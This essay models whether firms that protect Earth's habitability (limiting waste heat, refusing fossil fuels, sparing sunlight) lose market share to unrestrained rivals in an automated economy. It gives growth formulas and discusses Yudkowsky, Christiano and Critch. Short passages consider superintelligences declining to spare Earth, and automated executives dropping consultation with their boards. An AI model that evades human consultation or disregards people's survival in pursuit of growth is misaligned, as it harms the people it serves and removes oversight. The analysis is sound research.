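Earth may be uninhabitable by the time a firm's share of the economy has fallen to 48%, even though that loss seems very small. The damage depends on the absolute size of the harmful part of the economy, not on its share.

Suppose the ceiling is 100 times the size of today's economy. Mullan and Haqq-Misra describe a similar limit from a 1975 paper by the astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner, who thought civilisation should accept no more than about 1°C of warming from waste heat. He estimated that using 2,100 TW, about a hundred times today's energy use, would cause that much warming. Suppose also that unrestrained firms begin with 10% of the economy, and that restrained firms hold the other 90%, pay a 1% cost, and grow without doing any damage.

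With today's economy as 1, the unrestrained firms start at 0.1 and reach the ceiling by themselves when they have grown to 100. That is a thousandfold increase:

log₂ 1,000 = 9.97 doublings

The odds start at 0.9/0.1 = 9, and over the same period they become

9 × 1,000^(−0.01) = 8.4

which is a share of 8.4/9.4, or 89%. The restrained firms have lost less than one percentage point, and the unrestrained firms have reached the ceiling anyway. Cutting the restraint cost to zero would keep the restrained share at 90% without delaying the damage by a day.

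Restraining a larger share of the economy does surprisingly little to delay reaching the ceiling. If every firm were unrestrained, the economy would reach it after 6.6 doublings. With 90% of the economy restrained it takes ten, and with 99% restrained it takes 13.3. Each tenfold cut in the unrestrained firms' starting size adds only 3.3 doublings, or about three years in an economy that doubles annually. Mullan and Haqq-Misra make a similar point about human populations, where "renegade" groups with slightly higher growth rates can come to dominate the total population within a few generations.

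Market share still matters because it gives firms power. Firms with 89% of the economy could probably buy up the farmland, or persuade a government to shut the others down. But the economy would reach Earth's limits before their lead had shrunk enough to alarm anyone, so they would have to act on the total damage rather than wait for a worrying drop in their own market share.

### A firm that stops growing

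If waste heat sets the ceiling, no firm on Earth can grow cleanly forever, so a restrained firm eventually has to stop growing. If the 90% in the example run on solar panels that add 30% as much heat per unit of energy as other sources do, the economy reaches the ceiling after about eight doublings instead of ten.

The harshest form of restraint is to stop growing. A firm that stops gives up all its potential growth to protect habitability, so c equals 1 and the odds become 2^(−n), halving each time the rival doubles. From an equal start, the restrained firm's share falls to 33% after one doubling, 20% after two, 11% after three and less than 1% after seven. A firm with a 1% cost would take 700 doublings to fall that far.

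Suppose two equal firms together reach 10,000 TW, close to the 6°C limit. The restrained firm stops at 5,000 TW. Its rival keeps growing, since machines can work in heat that would kill people, until it uses the rest of the sunlight reaching Earth. By then the rival has doubled its power use about five more times. The restrained firm's share has fallen from 50% to 3% (5,000 of 173,000 TW), and Earth has become uninhabitable despite that firm's restraint.

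Stopping delays the ceiling somewhat if enough firms do it. Suppose the ceiling is again 100, but every firm's growth adds heat at the full rate. If the firms with 90% of the economy stop now, the rest reach the ceiling after ten doublings instead of 6.6. By then, the restrained firms' share has fallen from 90% to about 1%.

A stop that binds every firm works much better. Balbi and Lingam list an end to growth, extinction and expansion into space as three possible futures for a technological species. They note that slower growth only delays the heat limit, because the limit is a fixed amount of power. Mullan and Haqq-Misra plot an example in which energy use levels off at 2,000 exajoules a year, about three times today's, and never comes near the dangerous range. If all firms stopped growing together at that level, growth would no longer change their shares, although they would still compete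 to replace worn-out capital.

Zhu and Zhu reject halting growth. They argue that systems which stop developing eventually fail, and that AI could instead cool the planet by removing waste from human activity. Each joule spent on computing might, for example, save ten joules elsewhere. But these savings are limited because all human activity uses only about 20 TW. Eliminating all of that use would make room for only 20 TW of machines, a trivial amount for an economy heading towards 10,000 TW. Zhu and Zhu also warn that unchecked growth in computing could overtake the savings.

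### Expanding into space

Moving industry off the planet avoids the heat limit only if the energy is used there too. Collecting sunlight in orbit and beaming the power down would warm Earth just as a reactor on the ground would. Engineers could also shade Earth to offset the waste heat, but the planet absorbs only about 120,000 TW of sunlight. Blocking all of it would offset the heat from no more than 12.6 doublings, and crops would die well before the shading reached that level.

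Factories and data centres in space would keep their heat away from Earth. They are hard to cool because heat can leave them only as radiation in a vacuum. Zhu and Zhu expect large orbital data centres to need radiators covering several square kilometres. Rocket launches also release heat, so a data centre has to run long enough to keep more heat off Earth than its launch added.

In the long run, expanding into space could make restraint a very small sacrifice. Earth intercepts less than one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so a firm that left all of that light alone would give up almost none of the energy it could eventually collect. If the firm built a complete shell of collectors inside Earth's orbit, it would also have to leave a gap for sunlight to reach Earth, which a firm without any restraint might not do.

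If an economy on Earth doubles every year, its waste heat warms the planet by 6°C in about nine years. Firms that wait until space industry is ready lose half their odds with each doubling, while rivals that keep building on Earth may reach space with far more capital.

Growth into space may be better for Earth, but it shrinks a restrained firm's share further because a continuing restraint cost has more time to compound. Over the 44 doublings needed to reach the Sun's whole output, a firm with a 10% cost falls from half of the economy to about 4%, compared with 29% if growth stops at the sunlight reaching Earth.

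Beyond the limit set by the Sun, the number of possible doublings again depends on the doubling time. An economy that spreads to other stars cannot expand faster than light, and the faster it grows, the fewer doublings it can complete before reaching that limit. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that growth at 1% a year could continue for 63 doublings, while growth at 15% could continue for only 51. Extending their formula to an economy that doubles every year gives about 45, barely one more than the Sun alone allows. By then the economy would have a radius of 4.3 light years, roughly the distance to the nearest star.

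## What protecting habitability might cost a firm

The share that a restrained firm keeps depends on its restraint cost, c, which depends on what the firm gives up. A fast-growing firm that refused to burn coal, oil and gas could give up between a seventh and two-fifths of its growth. A firm that spanned the solar system would give up less than a billionth of its energy by leaving Earth its sunlight. Some kinds of protection have a fixed cost that doesn't rise with the firm's output.

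### Refusing fossil fuels

*The AI Industrial Explosion* gives growth rates for an automated economy with different energy supplies. To calculate them, Binder replaced the whole electricity grid in his input-output model with one technology at a time and switched every other use of fuel to electricity. He assumed one unit of electricity does the work of three units of fuel, since electric motors waste less energy than engines. The solar and nuclear figures use projected 2030 costs. All the rates assume wartime-style factory use and leave out construction lags.

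| Energy supply | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's cost | 0.79 |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas five times as costly | 0.58 |
| Nuclear | 0.50 |
| Solar with four-hour batteries | 0.45 |

The higher oil and gas cost stands for depletion, when the easy deposits have gone and each barrel takes more equipment to extract.

To turn these rates into a restraint cost, divide the gap between the two firms' growth rates by the faster rate. The restrained firm fares worst if it runs on solar power while its rival burns cheap fossil fuel:

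gap = 0.79 − 0.45 = 0.34 a year

c = 0.34/0.79 = 43%

time for the odds to halve = 0.693/0.34 = 2.0 years

odds after ten years = e^(−3.4) = 0.033, a share of about 3%

It fares best if it runs on nuclear power and its rival has only depleted fossil fuel:

gap = 0.58 − 0.50 = 0.08 a year

c = 0.08/0.58 = 14%

time for the odds to halve = 0.693/0.08 = 8.7 years

odds after ten years = e^(−0.8) = 0.45, a share of about 31%

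Solar with batteries against depleted fuel falls in between, with a cost of 22% and a share of 21% after ten years.

The 3% figure depends on the rival growing at 0.79 a year for ten years, or about 2,700-fold, which it probably couldn't do. Binder estimates that the world has already extracted half of its recoverable oil, and that the rest could not supply the energy to build five times today's capital stock. Gas would become a constraint at eight to ten times today's stock. Coal would last longer, but the recoverable amount is only about 74 times what went into building today's capital, enough for roughly six doublings. Only a rival that began as a small part of the world economy could grow 2,700-fold on fossil fuel.

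Suppose instead that the rival has cheap fuel for its first two doublings, which take 1.75 years, and uses depleted fuel for the rest of the decade. The solar firm's share after ten years is then 16%. If the fuel runs out after a third doubling and the rival has to build the same solar plants, the two firms grow at the same rate from then on, and the solar firm's share stops falling at about 32%. That would save the solar firm, but the rival would already have burned most of the world's oil.

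The calculation also treats the restrained firm as a complete economy in which no supplier uses fossil fuel. A firm that put solar panels on its own factories but still bought steel made with coal would lose much less share, though it would also do much less to protect habitability.

### What could close or reverse the gap

Batteries account for most of the solar firm's disadvantage. Without them, at 2030 costs, solar power supports growth of 0.68 a year and wind 0.65, both higher than depleted fossil fuel supports. If a solar firm grew at 0.68 and its rival at 0.58, the solar firm's odds would double every seven years, and its share would reach 73% after ten. But Binder's factories run day and night, so a firm without batteries would have to find other power after dark or stop its machines. He notes that a real grid would mix several sources and would also need transmission lines and backup,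 which his model omits.

Falling prices help less. Solar with batteries supports growth of 0.37 a year at 2023 costs and 0.49 at projected 2035 costs, which narrows its gap with depleted fuel to 0.09 and with cheap fuel to 0.30. Nuclear hardly improves, from 0.48 to 0.51, and the long construction times of nuclear plants would further slow a firm that relied on them.

Better factories would widen the gap. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses leaner production methods and removes equipment that only serves human workers. Growth with fossil fuel rises to 1.15 a year, while an economy running on solar panels reaches only 0.48, which implies a restraint cost of 58%. Solar power has become the slowest part of the system, so faster machine tools help little. Today's electricity industry can produce enough to replace its own capital in about a month, but one built from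 solar panels needs 1.6 years.

New energy technology could eliminate the problem. Binder sketches a solar panel that resembles the plastic sheeting farmers lay over crops more than a modern glass module. It would last one year instead of 25 and use very little material. With iron-air batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, it would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. If the factories and their construction time are included, the energy supply could double in roughly 16 days.

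Energy would then no longer hold the restrained firm back. Binder calculates that free energy would raise growth from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, so a firm with these panels might outgrow a rival that kept burning fuel. But the rival could buy the same panels, so the restraint cost would more likely be near zero. The design is also speculative, because it relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale and on a battery catalyst that has worked for hundreds of hours but would have to last a year. Known reserves of caesium and iodine would run out at about 100 TW, roughly five times present energy use. Binder thinks that seawater could supply iodine and that cells without caesium should be possible.

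### Climate costs as a share of GDP

Estimates for today's economy are much lower. According to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, limiting warming to 2°C or less would leave world GDP "just a few percentage points lower" in 2050 than current policies would (quoted in Euronews, 2022). The estimate excludes the benefit of avoiding climate damage. Zero Carbon Analytics' *IPCC AR6 WGIII Investing in a net zero economy* (2022) compares the loss with the IPCC's projection that GDP will at least double between 2020 and 2050.

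If "a few" means 3%, the formula for the odds converts the loss into a restraint cost, c. For an economy that doubles once and ends 3% smaller than it could have been, 2^(−c) = 0.97, so c is 4.4%. The IPCC's *Mitigation pathways compatible with long-term goals* gives a range for GDP growth of 2.7% to 4.1% a year. Growth at those rates multiplies GDP by 2.2 to 3.3 over thirty years, which lowers c to between 3.8% and 2.5%. Over that period, the 3% loss reduces yearly growth by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

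In a separate estimate, the Boston Consulting Group and the University of Cambridge put the investment needed to cut emissions and adapt to warming at 1% to 2% of cumulative world GDP, according to Semafor's *Climate change could slash global GDP by a third by century's end*.

How much spending 1% of GDP reduces growth depends largely on what the money would otherwise have bought. Suppose that out of every $100 of output, Americans consume $80, spend $15 on replacements and put $5 into new capital, roughly as Binder describes today's economy. Paying $1 for clean air by consuming less wouldn't change growth, but taking that dollar out of new capital would reduce growth by a fifth. An automated firm that consumes nothing might spend $17 on replacements and $83 on new capital, so spending $1 on clean air would reduce its growth by 1.2%.

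GDP forecasts also usually compare levels in a given year. A one-off loss of 3% leaves an economy permanently 3% smaller than it would have been, while a 3% lower growth rate puts it further behind each time the economy doubles. So the IPCC plots the growth rate of consumption separately from the loss of GDP in 2030, 2050 and 2100.

Some estimates suggest that the cost could be negative. The UK government's *Global consequences of climate overshoot pathways* finds that cutting emissions earlier could raise world growth between 2020 and 2050, because countries would invest sooner in using energy and materials efficiently. An opinion article in Scientific American reports that solar power has become cheaper than fossil fuel in most countries. An unrestrained firm would make profitable investments like these anyway, so they don't give the restrained firm an advantage unless its rival overlooks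 them. Avoiding climate damage, even a lot of it, also gives the restrained firm no advantage if both firms benefit equally.

It may seem odd that solar power can be the cheaper option today and still slow a machine economy down. The reason is that a solar plant requires nearly all of its cost in advance, while a gas plant pays for much of its energy as it goes. Suppose a solar plant costs $1,000, and a gas plant with the same output costs $400 and burns $60 of gas a year. Both wear out at 4% a year. If investors want a 5% return, the yearly costs are

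solar: $1,000 × (0.05 + 0.04) = $90

gas: $400 × (0.05 + 0.04) + $60 = $96

But a firm that could grow at 0.79 a year loses that much growth on whatever capital it ties up in power plants:

solar: $1,000 × (0.79 + 0.04) = $830

gas: $400 × (0.79 + 0.04) + $60 = $392

The price of gas would also rise, since wells and pipelines need capital too. Fossil fuel still supports faster growth in Binder's model, which accounts for this. So for a firm that doubles every year or two, his range of 14% to 43% is a better guide to the cost of refusing fossil fuel than the few percent in forecasts for today's economy, at least until better solar technology arrives.

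### A bill that stays the same size

Protecting a fixed area of farmland or forest is different, because the area doesn't grow with the firm. Let K be the restrained firm's capital, K₀ its starting value, and F the fixed yearly bill for the reserve, including the output that the firm could have made there. The firm's capital then changes each year by

K' = gK − F

To solve this, subtract F/g from K. Since F/g is constant, the difference changes at the same speed as K:

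(K − F/g)' = gK − F = g(K − F/g)

The difference therefore grows exponentially at the full rate g, and

K = F/g + (K₀ − F/g)e^(gt)

The rival has K₀e^(gt). Dividing one by the other gives

odds after t years = 1 − (F/gK₀) × (1 − e^(−gt))

The firm starts with gK₀ of output to reinvest each year, so F/gK₀ is the bill as a fraction of that initial output. If that fraction is 1%, the odds are 0.995 after one doubling of the rival and 0.9925 after two. They approach 0.99 but never fall below it, so the restrained firm ends up 1% smaller than its rival, however long both keep growing. In effect, it sets aside 1% of its initial capital to pay the bill forever, and the other 99% grows as fast as the rival does. A cost of 1% of output would instead lower the odds with every doubling.

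A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small firm's output. A reserve that takes 1% of one firm's reinvestable output would take half that of a firm one-fiftieth its size, and the smaller firm would end up half as large as an otherwise equal rival that didn't pay for the reserve. If the cost exceeds a firm's reinvestable output, the firm shrinks until it fails. A firm could make the cost trivial by growing a thousandfold before it starts paying, but its rivals might have built on the land by then.

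The bill also grows if the land becomes more valuable. Suppose it starts at 1% and grows at a rate h, slower than the rival's growth rate g. The same method gives a final loss of 1% × g/(g − h). The restrained firm ends up 2% smaller if the bill grows half as fast as the rival, and 10% smaller if the bill grows nine-tenths as fast.

If the bill grows as fast as the rival, the restrained firm's loss would keep growing until it ran out of capital after 144 doublings. But over the 13 doublings that Earth's sunlight allows, it would lose only about 9% relative to its rival, almost exactly what it would lose from an ordinary 1% restraint cost.

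### Sparing Earth its sunlight

Leaving Earth its sunlight seems to require giving up very few resources. People who want AI to advance as fast as possible sometimes argue that superintelligences, meaning AIs far more capable than humans, would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky replies that being able to spare something doesn't mean wanting to.

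He puts the cost of leaving Earth its light at about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, yet Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can spare it. Yudkowsky says that whether Arnault wants to pay does almost all the work in the argument, and his wealth very little. An AI that did care about people wouldn't even need a large solar system. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts in total, which is less than a two-hundred-thousandth of the sunlight reaching Earth. (Growing food outdoors takes far more.)

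Yudkowsky argues that humans may not be able to pay for the sunlight through trade. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trading even when one makes everything more efficiently, but he says this result assumes that both parties survive. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, though often not enough to cover the cost of their hay. Similarly, a superintelligence could gain more by using the sunlight itself than by trading for anything people could make with it.

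Several readers objected to the comparison with Arnault. One pointed out that he has given tens of millions of dollars to charity, so it would have been right to predict that he would spare a little for the less fortunate. Another thought he would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction. A defender of Yudkowsky replied that humans would be only one of many causes an AI might support, including all the earlier AIs that might want a planet of their own.

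Readers also cited the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that superintelligences might care about people a little. That could be enough if the sacrifice were less than a billionth. But an AI that cared a little might not care enough to give up the use of Earth's rock and metal as well as its light. It might also decide that keeping people as computer copies would take fewer resources than keeping a planet, which would save the people without preserving habitability.

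The growth model can be used to calculate only the size of the cost. With c at 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, the odds halve once every 2.2 billion doublings, but the economy can double only about 44 times before it uses the Sun's whole output. Competition would never drive out a firm for leaving Earth its sunlight, so Earth's habitability would depend on whether firms wanted to do so. With fossil fuels, a firm that wants to protect Earth may still lose most of its share within ten years.

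A firm gives up so little by leaving sunlight for people only if it can collect sunlight elsewhere. While industry remains on Earth, a firm that leaves half of its land uncovered for people can collect only half as much solar power as a rival that has the same amount of land and covers all of it.

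## Reinvestment and returns to scale

All the share losses so far assume that the unrestrained rival reinvests all its output. Real firms also pay their owners, and if the rival pays out enough, the restrained firm can protect habitability without falling behind. The calculations also assume that large firms grow at the same proportional rate as small ones. If large firms grow faster, a restraint cost of 1% can halve the odds within seven doublings of the rival instead of 100.

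### The break-even reinvestment rate

Let A be the yearly output of one unit of capital, and let s be the rival's reinvestment rate, the fraction of its output that it turns into new capital. The rival then grows at sA. A restrained firm that reinvests everything left after its restraint cost grows at (1 − c)A. The two keep pace when

1 − c = s

With a restraint cost of 5%, the break-even reinvestment rate is 95%. If the rival reinvests only 90% and pays the rest to its owners, then by the time it has doubled 20 times, the restrained firm has doubled 20 × 0.95/0.90 = 21.1 times, and its share has risen from 50% to 68%. If the rival reinvests 97%, the restrained firm loses share, but the ratio of its share to the rival's halves every 49 doublings of the rival, compared with every 20 if the rival reinvested everything.

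The restrained firm can keep up with its rival if its owners bear the cost of restraint. Suppose both firms would normally reinvest 80% of output and pay out 20%. If the restrained firm takes its 5% cost entirely from payouts, its owners receive a quarter less, but it still reinvests 80% and keeps up. If it cuts payouts and reinvestment in the same proportion, it reinvests 76% and the odds halve every 20 doublings, as before.

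Savings rates can matter far more than restraint. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder imagines two equally large countries that would each grow at 0.80 a year if they saved everything. One does, while the other saves half and grows at 0.40. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second (e^(0.40 × 2) = 2.2). If the first country spent 5% of its output on habitability and saved the rest, it would grow at 0.76 and still produce 2.05 times as much.

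How much a rival would really save is uncertain. Binder uses the Ramsey model, in which a planner chooses how much to save so that people get the most satisfaction over time. The economy then grows at

(growth rate with full reinvestment − discount rate)/η

The discount rate measures how much less people care about later satisfaction, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to them as they get richer. When the discount rate is small, the planner saves roughly 1/η of output. Binder cites estimates of η between about 1 and 2, and a survey of more than 200 economists whose most common answer was 1 and whose average was 1.35. With an η of 2, the rival saves half, and a restrained firm could spend the other half on habitability and keep up. At 1.35, it could spend about 26%. At 1, the rival saves nearly everything, so a restrained firm that kept up would have almost nothing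 left to spend on habitability.

For his four levels of factory use, Binder's illustrative Ramsey growth rates are 0.23, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.57 a year, compared with 0.45, 0.55, 0.59 and 0.95 with full reinvestment. The rival therefore grows at 51% to 60% of its maximum rate. A restrained firm that reinvested the rest of its output could match the rival's growth with a restraint cost of up to 40% to 49%, depending on the level of factory use. Refusing fossil fuel might cost 14% to 43%, and nearly all of that range is within the limit.

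But the Ramsey planner has no competitors. Binder points out that firms compete for market share and countries for power, and that when returns are high, anyone who invests more can overtake the rest in a few years. The restrained firm could therefore also be overtaken by a newcomer that reinvests all its output. Suppose a restrained firm with a 5% cost holds 49% of the economy, a firm that reinvests half its output holds 50%, and the newcomer holds 1%. After the newcomer has doubled 13 times, about as many times as Earth's sunlight allows, the restrained firm holds roughly 95%, the firm that reinvests half holds 2%, and the newcomer holds 3%. The newcomer would overtake the restrained firm only after 112 doublings.

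Saving may also matter less in the first two years after full automation, when a shortage of machines limits growth in Binder's model no matter how much the economy reinvests. During those years a firm could probably spend some of its output other than machines on habitability with very little effect on its growth.

### Does selection favour whoever saves most?

Selection could favour saving without favouring indifference to people. Christiano (2013) argued in *Why might the future be good?* that anyone who cares about the future has reason to survive and gather resources, whatever they eventually want to do with them. Someone who wants a universe full of happy people would be foolish to spend everything on happiness now while someone else fills the universe with copies of themselves. Christiano concluded that natural selection favours patience. Patient investors, for example, earn higher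 returns and end up with most of the wealth.

Christiano accepted that history looks different, and gave two reasons. Animals can't plan far ahead, so they evolved drives that make them multiply without a plan. People can plan, but they can't pass on their values accurately. A charitable foundation, for example, has to hire staff to grow, and its values drift towards theirs over time. He expected machines to remove both obstacles, since their makers could choose the next generation's values directly. One reader objected that machines with stable values and long-term plans might be too inefficient to survive against other designs.

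*Should we expect the future to be good?* (Crawford, 2024) models the argument with the replicator equation. If patient people who share Christiano's values start at 1% of the population and spread 50% faster than impatient people, they make up 60% after ten years. Crawford then adds fanatics, who also care about the future but want something terrible from it. They start at 0.2% and spread 20% faster than the well-meaning group. The well-meaning group's share now peaks at just over 20% and then falls, while the fanatics' share keeps rising. Crawford chose these rates for illustration, but they show a gap in the argument, which is that selection for patience could put almost anyone in charge, including a firm whose long-term goal is to cover the planet with factories.

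In a 2021 exchange with Christiano about the Production Web, Critch argued that firms with no plan for their resources except to acquire more tend to beat firms with other goals, such as good relationships between people and their children. Christiano replied that such firms would win very slowly. Christiano estimated that if the average saver reinvests 99% and he reinvests 95%, his share of the world falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold.

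The simple formula gives a loss of less than half. His growth rate is 0.95/0.99, or 96%, of the average, so when the economy grows 10,000-fold, his share is multiplied by 10,000^(−0.04), or 0.69, a fall of 31%. He would lose half only if replacing worn-out capital used up almost half of output. Christiano's reply holds either way, because Earth's sunlight could not power even 10,000-fold growth.

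Critch agreed that supporting humans would cost very little in the long run. He worried more about the early years, when company boards might tell their automated chief executives to stop consulting them because the meetings slowed the company down. In the growth model, skipping these consultations raises A, the output from each unit of capital, but doesn't change s. A firm that gets 10% more from its capital this way has the same advantage as if its competitor had a restraint cost of 9% (1 − 1/1.1). If the competitor already saves everything, it can't make up the difference by saving more.

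Christiano thought an AI that harmed its owners whenever they stopped checking on it was badly made. He also asked why people who care about human welfare couldn't invest as heavily as anyone else. Critch answered that the easiest way for them to gain influence might be to copy growth-only firms or buy shares in them, which would make such firms more common. This could well happen, but it doesn't explain how those firms gained their lead. They therefore disagree mostly about whether protecting people makes a firm less productive, which can't be determined from the savings rate.

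Saving on this scale is also rare today. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson notes that financial returns have long exceeded economic growth, so an organisation that cared about the distant future could buy influence over it cheaply by reinvesting its returns. Few do, and he considers three explanations. Genes may still set human patience, and since a child carries only half of a parent's genes, evolution would lead parents to value the future about half as much with each generation. Organisations may have learned to distrust long-term plans and large sums that people can steal. Or cultures may not yet have found reliable ways to hold assets for centuries, which is roughly the explanation he favours.

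Under any of these explanations, rivals run by people will probably keep reinvesting at well below the break-even rate, but rivals run by AI might not, because they need not inherit human impatience or trust human managers with the money.

### Growing first and protecting later

Christiano's argument suggests that the restrained firm could reinvest everything now, keep up with its rival, and spend on habitability once it is rich. This works for goals that can wait. A civilisation that wants to fill distant galaxies with happy people loses little by colonising them first and making them habitable later, since nobody lives there yet who could die in the meantime.

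A firm can't put off protecting habitability in the same way. If a firm with a 5% cost delays paying it for nine doublings, it then holds 50% of the economy, compared with 42% if it had paid from the start. But by then waste heat alone would have warmed Earth by about 6°C, and the firm would have caused half of that warming. Earth would cool if the machines stopped, and a rich firm could clean up rivers or rebuild soil, but it could not bring back the people who had died, and probably not most of the extinct species.

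Delay also only postpones the loss of share. If the firm pays nothing for m doublings and the rival doubles n times in all, the final odds are 2^(−c(n − m)). At any date, waiting one more doubling looks better for the firm's share than starting to pay. Meanwhile, outsiders can't tell a firm that intends to pay later from one that never will. A firm that keeps hiring or retraining its decision-makers for nine doublings may also no longer want to pay, as Christiano's example of the foundation suggests.

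A better plan is to pay early to protect what money can't replace and postpone the rest. Some of this protection is cheap, such as a reserve whose yearly cost stays fixed as the firm grows. Cleaning up reversible pollution can wait longer, as long as people survive it.

### Depreciation and slow growth

A restraint cost weighs more heavily on growth when a firm also has to replace worn-out capital. Call the fraction of capital that wears out each year δ. With full reinvestment, the rival grows at A − δ and the restrained firm at (1 − c)A − δ. The difference is cA, so as a fraction of the rival's growth rate the restrained firm loses

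cA/(A − δ)

The table uses a restraint cost of 5% and depreciation of 10% a year.

| Gross return (A) | Rival's growth rate | Restrained firm's growth rate | Loss as a share of the rival's growth | Years for the odds to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 75.5% | 5.6% | 15 |
| 30% | 20% | 18.5% | 7.5% | 46 |
| 20% | 10% | 9% | 10% | 69 |
| 12% | 2% | 1.4% | 30% | 116 |
| 10.5% | 0.5% | −0.025% | 105% | 132 |

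As growth slows, the odds take more years to halve, but the rival doubles fewer times in that period. In an economy growing at 2% a year, the odds halve after the rival has doubled only 3.3 times, so a limit on the number of doublings protects the restrained firm much less than the 5% figure suggests. In the last row, the restrained firm shrinks while its rival still grows. Even when the rival's total size stops growing, the two firms can still compete over replacement.

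Depreciation differs greatly between industries. In the US data that Binder uses, equipment loses 10% to 20% of its value a year and structures lose 2% to 4%. Utilities lose around 3% because their power plants and transmission lines last a long time, while electronics makers lose more than 15% on their equipment. If the gross return is 20% and restraint costs 5% of that return, a firm whose capital depreciates at 3% a year loses 5.9% of its growth, and one whose capital depreciates at 15% loses 20%. An AI firm that owns mostly chips is closer to the second case.

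Depreciation has a small effect in Binder's fast-growing economy. Structures make up about half of the capital there, so average depreciation is perhaps 9% a year. At his growth rate of 0.59 with construction lags, a 5% cost reduces the restrained firm's growth by about 5.8%. Depreciation doesn't change the break-even condition, because it lowers both firms' growth rates by the same δ.

### Money from outside investors

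Firms can also grow through outside investment. Suppose a rival earns a return of 30% a year after replacing worn-out capital, and restraint cuts a firm's return to 28.5%. If investors also add 30% to each firm's capital every year regardless of its returns, the rival grows at 60% and the restrained firm at 58.5%. The ratio of the restrained firm's capital to the rival's still takes 46 years to halve, but the rival doubles 40 times in that period instead of 20. If total growth is capped at a fixed level, the restrained firm therefore keeps more of its share than it would without outside investment.

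Investors who chase returns widen the gap in growth between the two firms. If each extra percentage point of return attracts new investment equal to 2% of a firm's capital, the 1.5-point difference in returns becomes a 4.5-point difference in growth, and the odds halve in 15 years. Borrowing also widens the gap. If both firms borrow as much as they own, each earns its return on twice the capital, which doubles the difference between their gains on their owners' money.

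A firm that is already ahead may find it easier to raise money. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how a leading AI company might use far better demonstrations to attract more investment, then spend it on most of the world's AI chips. But investors who care about habitability could keep the restrained firm from falling behind by adding 1.5% to its capital each year and taking nothing extra in return, which would mean paying the restraint cost themselves.

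### When size affects growth

Now let growth depend on size. The returns exponent, β, describes how a firm's yearly increase in capital, K', rises with the capital K it already has:

rival: K' = aK^β

restrained firm: K' = (1 − c)aK^β

Here a is a constant that both firms share. Dividing by K gives the rival's proportional growth rate, aK^(β−1). As the rival grows, this rate stays constant when β is 1, falls when β is below 1, and rises when β is above 1.

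To solve the rival's equation for any β other than 1, divide by K^β and integrate. If both firms start at size 1,

K^(1−β) = 1 + (1 − β)at

The restrained firm has the same solution with (1 − c)a in place of a. When the rival has grown by a factor of G, (1 − β)at equals G^(1−β) − 1. Put that into the restrained firm's solution and divide by the rival's size:

odds = [1 − c(1 − G^(β−1))]^(1/(1−β))

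When β is below 1, G^(β−1) shrinks towards zero as the rival grows, and the odds settle at

(1 − c)^(1/(1−β))

For β = 0.5, a 1% cost eventually reduces the odds to 0.99², or about 0.98, and a 10% cost reduces them to 0.81. The rival's lead stops widening because its larger size slows its growth more. This protection weakens as β approaches 1. At β = 0.9 the exponent is 10, and a 10% cost eventually reduces the odds to 0.35.

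When β is 2, the formula becomes

odds = 1/(1 + c(G − 1))

With a cost of 1%, the odds fall to one half when G − 1 = 100. By then the rival has grown 101-fold, or about 6.7 doublings, and the restrained firm has grown about 50-fold.

The restrained firm starts with a 50% share. The figures below show its share after the rival has doubled 13.1 times, which takes the rival from today's energy use to all the sunlight reaching Earth.

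| Returns exponent (β) | 1% cost | 5% cost | 10% cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.5% | 47% | 45% |
| 0.9 | 48% | 42% | 35% |
| 1 | 48% | 39% | 29% |
| 1.2 | 44% | 24% | 11% |
| 2 | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Diminishing returns barely change the result for a small cost, because Earth's limits already keep the loss small. With strongly increasing returns, those limits no longer keep it small. The formula also sets no upper bound on a growth rate that rises with size, so no real firm can follow it for long. With β = 2, the rival would become infinitely large at a definite date, when a restrained firm with a 1% cost would have grown only 100-fold.

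Increasing returns can also favour the restrained firm. When β is 2, a firm's growth rate is proportional to its size, so the restrained firm pulls ahead if its size times (1 − c) exceeds the rival's size. With a 5% cost, it needs to start only 5.3% larger (1/0.95 = 1.053). At β = 1.2, it needs to start 29% larger. A restrained firm that starts far enough ahead could therefore pay for habitability and still widen its lead, which would be impossible in the long run if returns were constant.

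### Which exponent fits AI firms?

The exponent matters only if a firm's growth depends on its own size. If growth speeds up or slows down for every firm at once, because technology spreads or ore gets scarcer, the odds are again G^(−c).

Some evidence suggests diminishing returns. The Foundation for American Innovation points to the difficulty of sustaining growth of even 3% a year in a frontier economy. Binder estimates that worsening ores would lower his growth rate of 0.79 by about 0.02 over the first several doublings of the economy. If "several" means three, a self-contained firm with its own mines would have a β of about 0.99. Firms that buy metal in the same market share the slowdown, so the slowdown wouldn't help the restrained firm.

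The best starting point for increasing returns is Davidson and Hadshar's estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If n doublings in size double the growth rate, β is 1 + 1/n, so the estimate implies a β between 1.2 and 2. At a β of 1.2, a 1% cost halves the odds after about 20 doublings. But the estimate comes from past falls in costs across whole industries, where firms learned from one another. It would apply to a single firm only if that firm kept what it learned to itself.

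Forethought uses the β = 2 curve to ask whether one country could outgrow all the others after AI automates the economy. It finds several forces that would work against this. Countries that trade behave more like one large economy, so a country with a quarter of world output can't outgrow the rest by itself. Countries that are behind can also copy what the leader had to invent, as Japan and China did while catching up with the US. Similarly, OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of how performance rose with computing time, made it much easier for others to build similar systems.

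Forethought also notes that growth has recently been roughly exponential, with countries doubling their output about every 30 years. Its argument for acceleration is based on what AI might make possible, so it doesn't measure β for AI firms.

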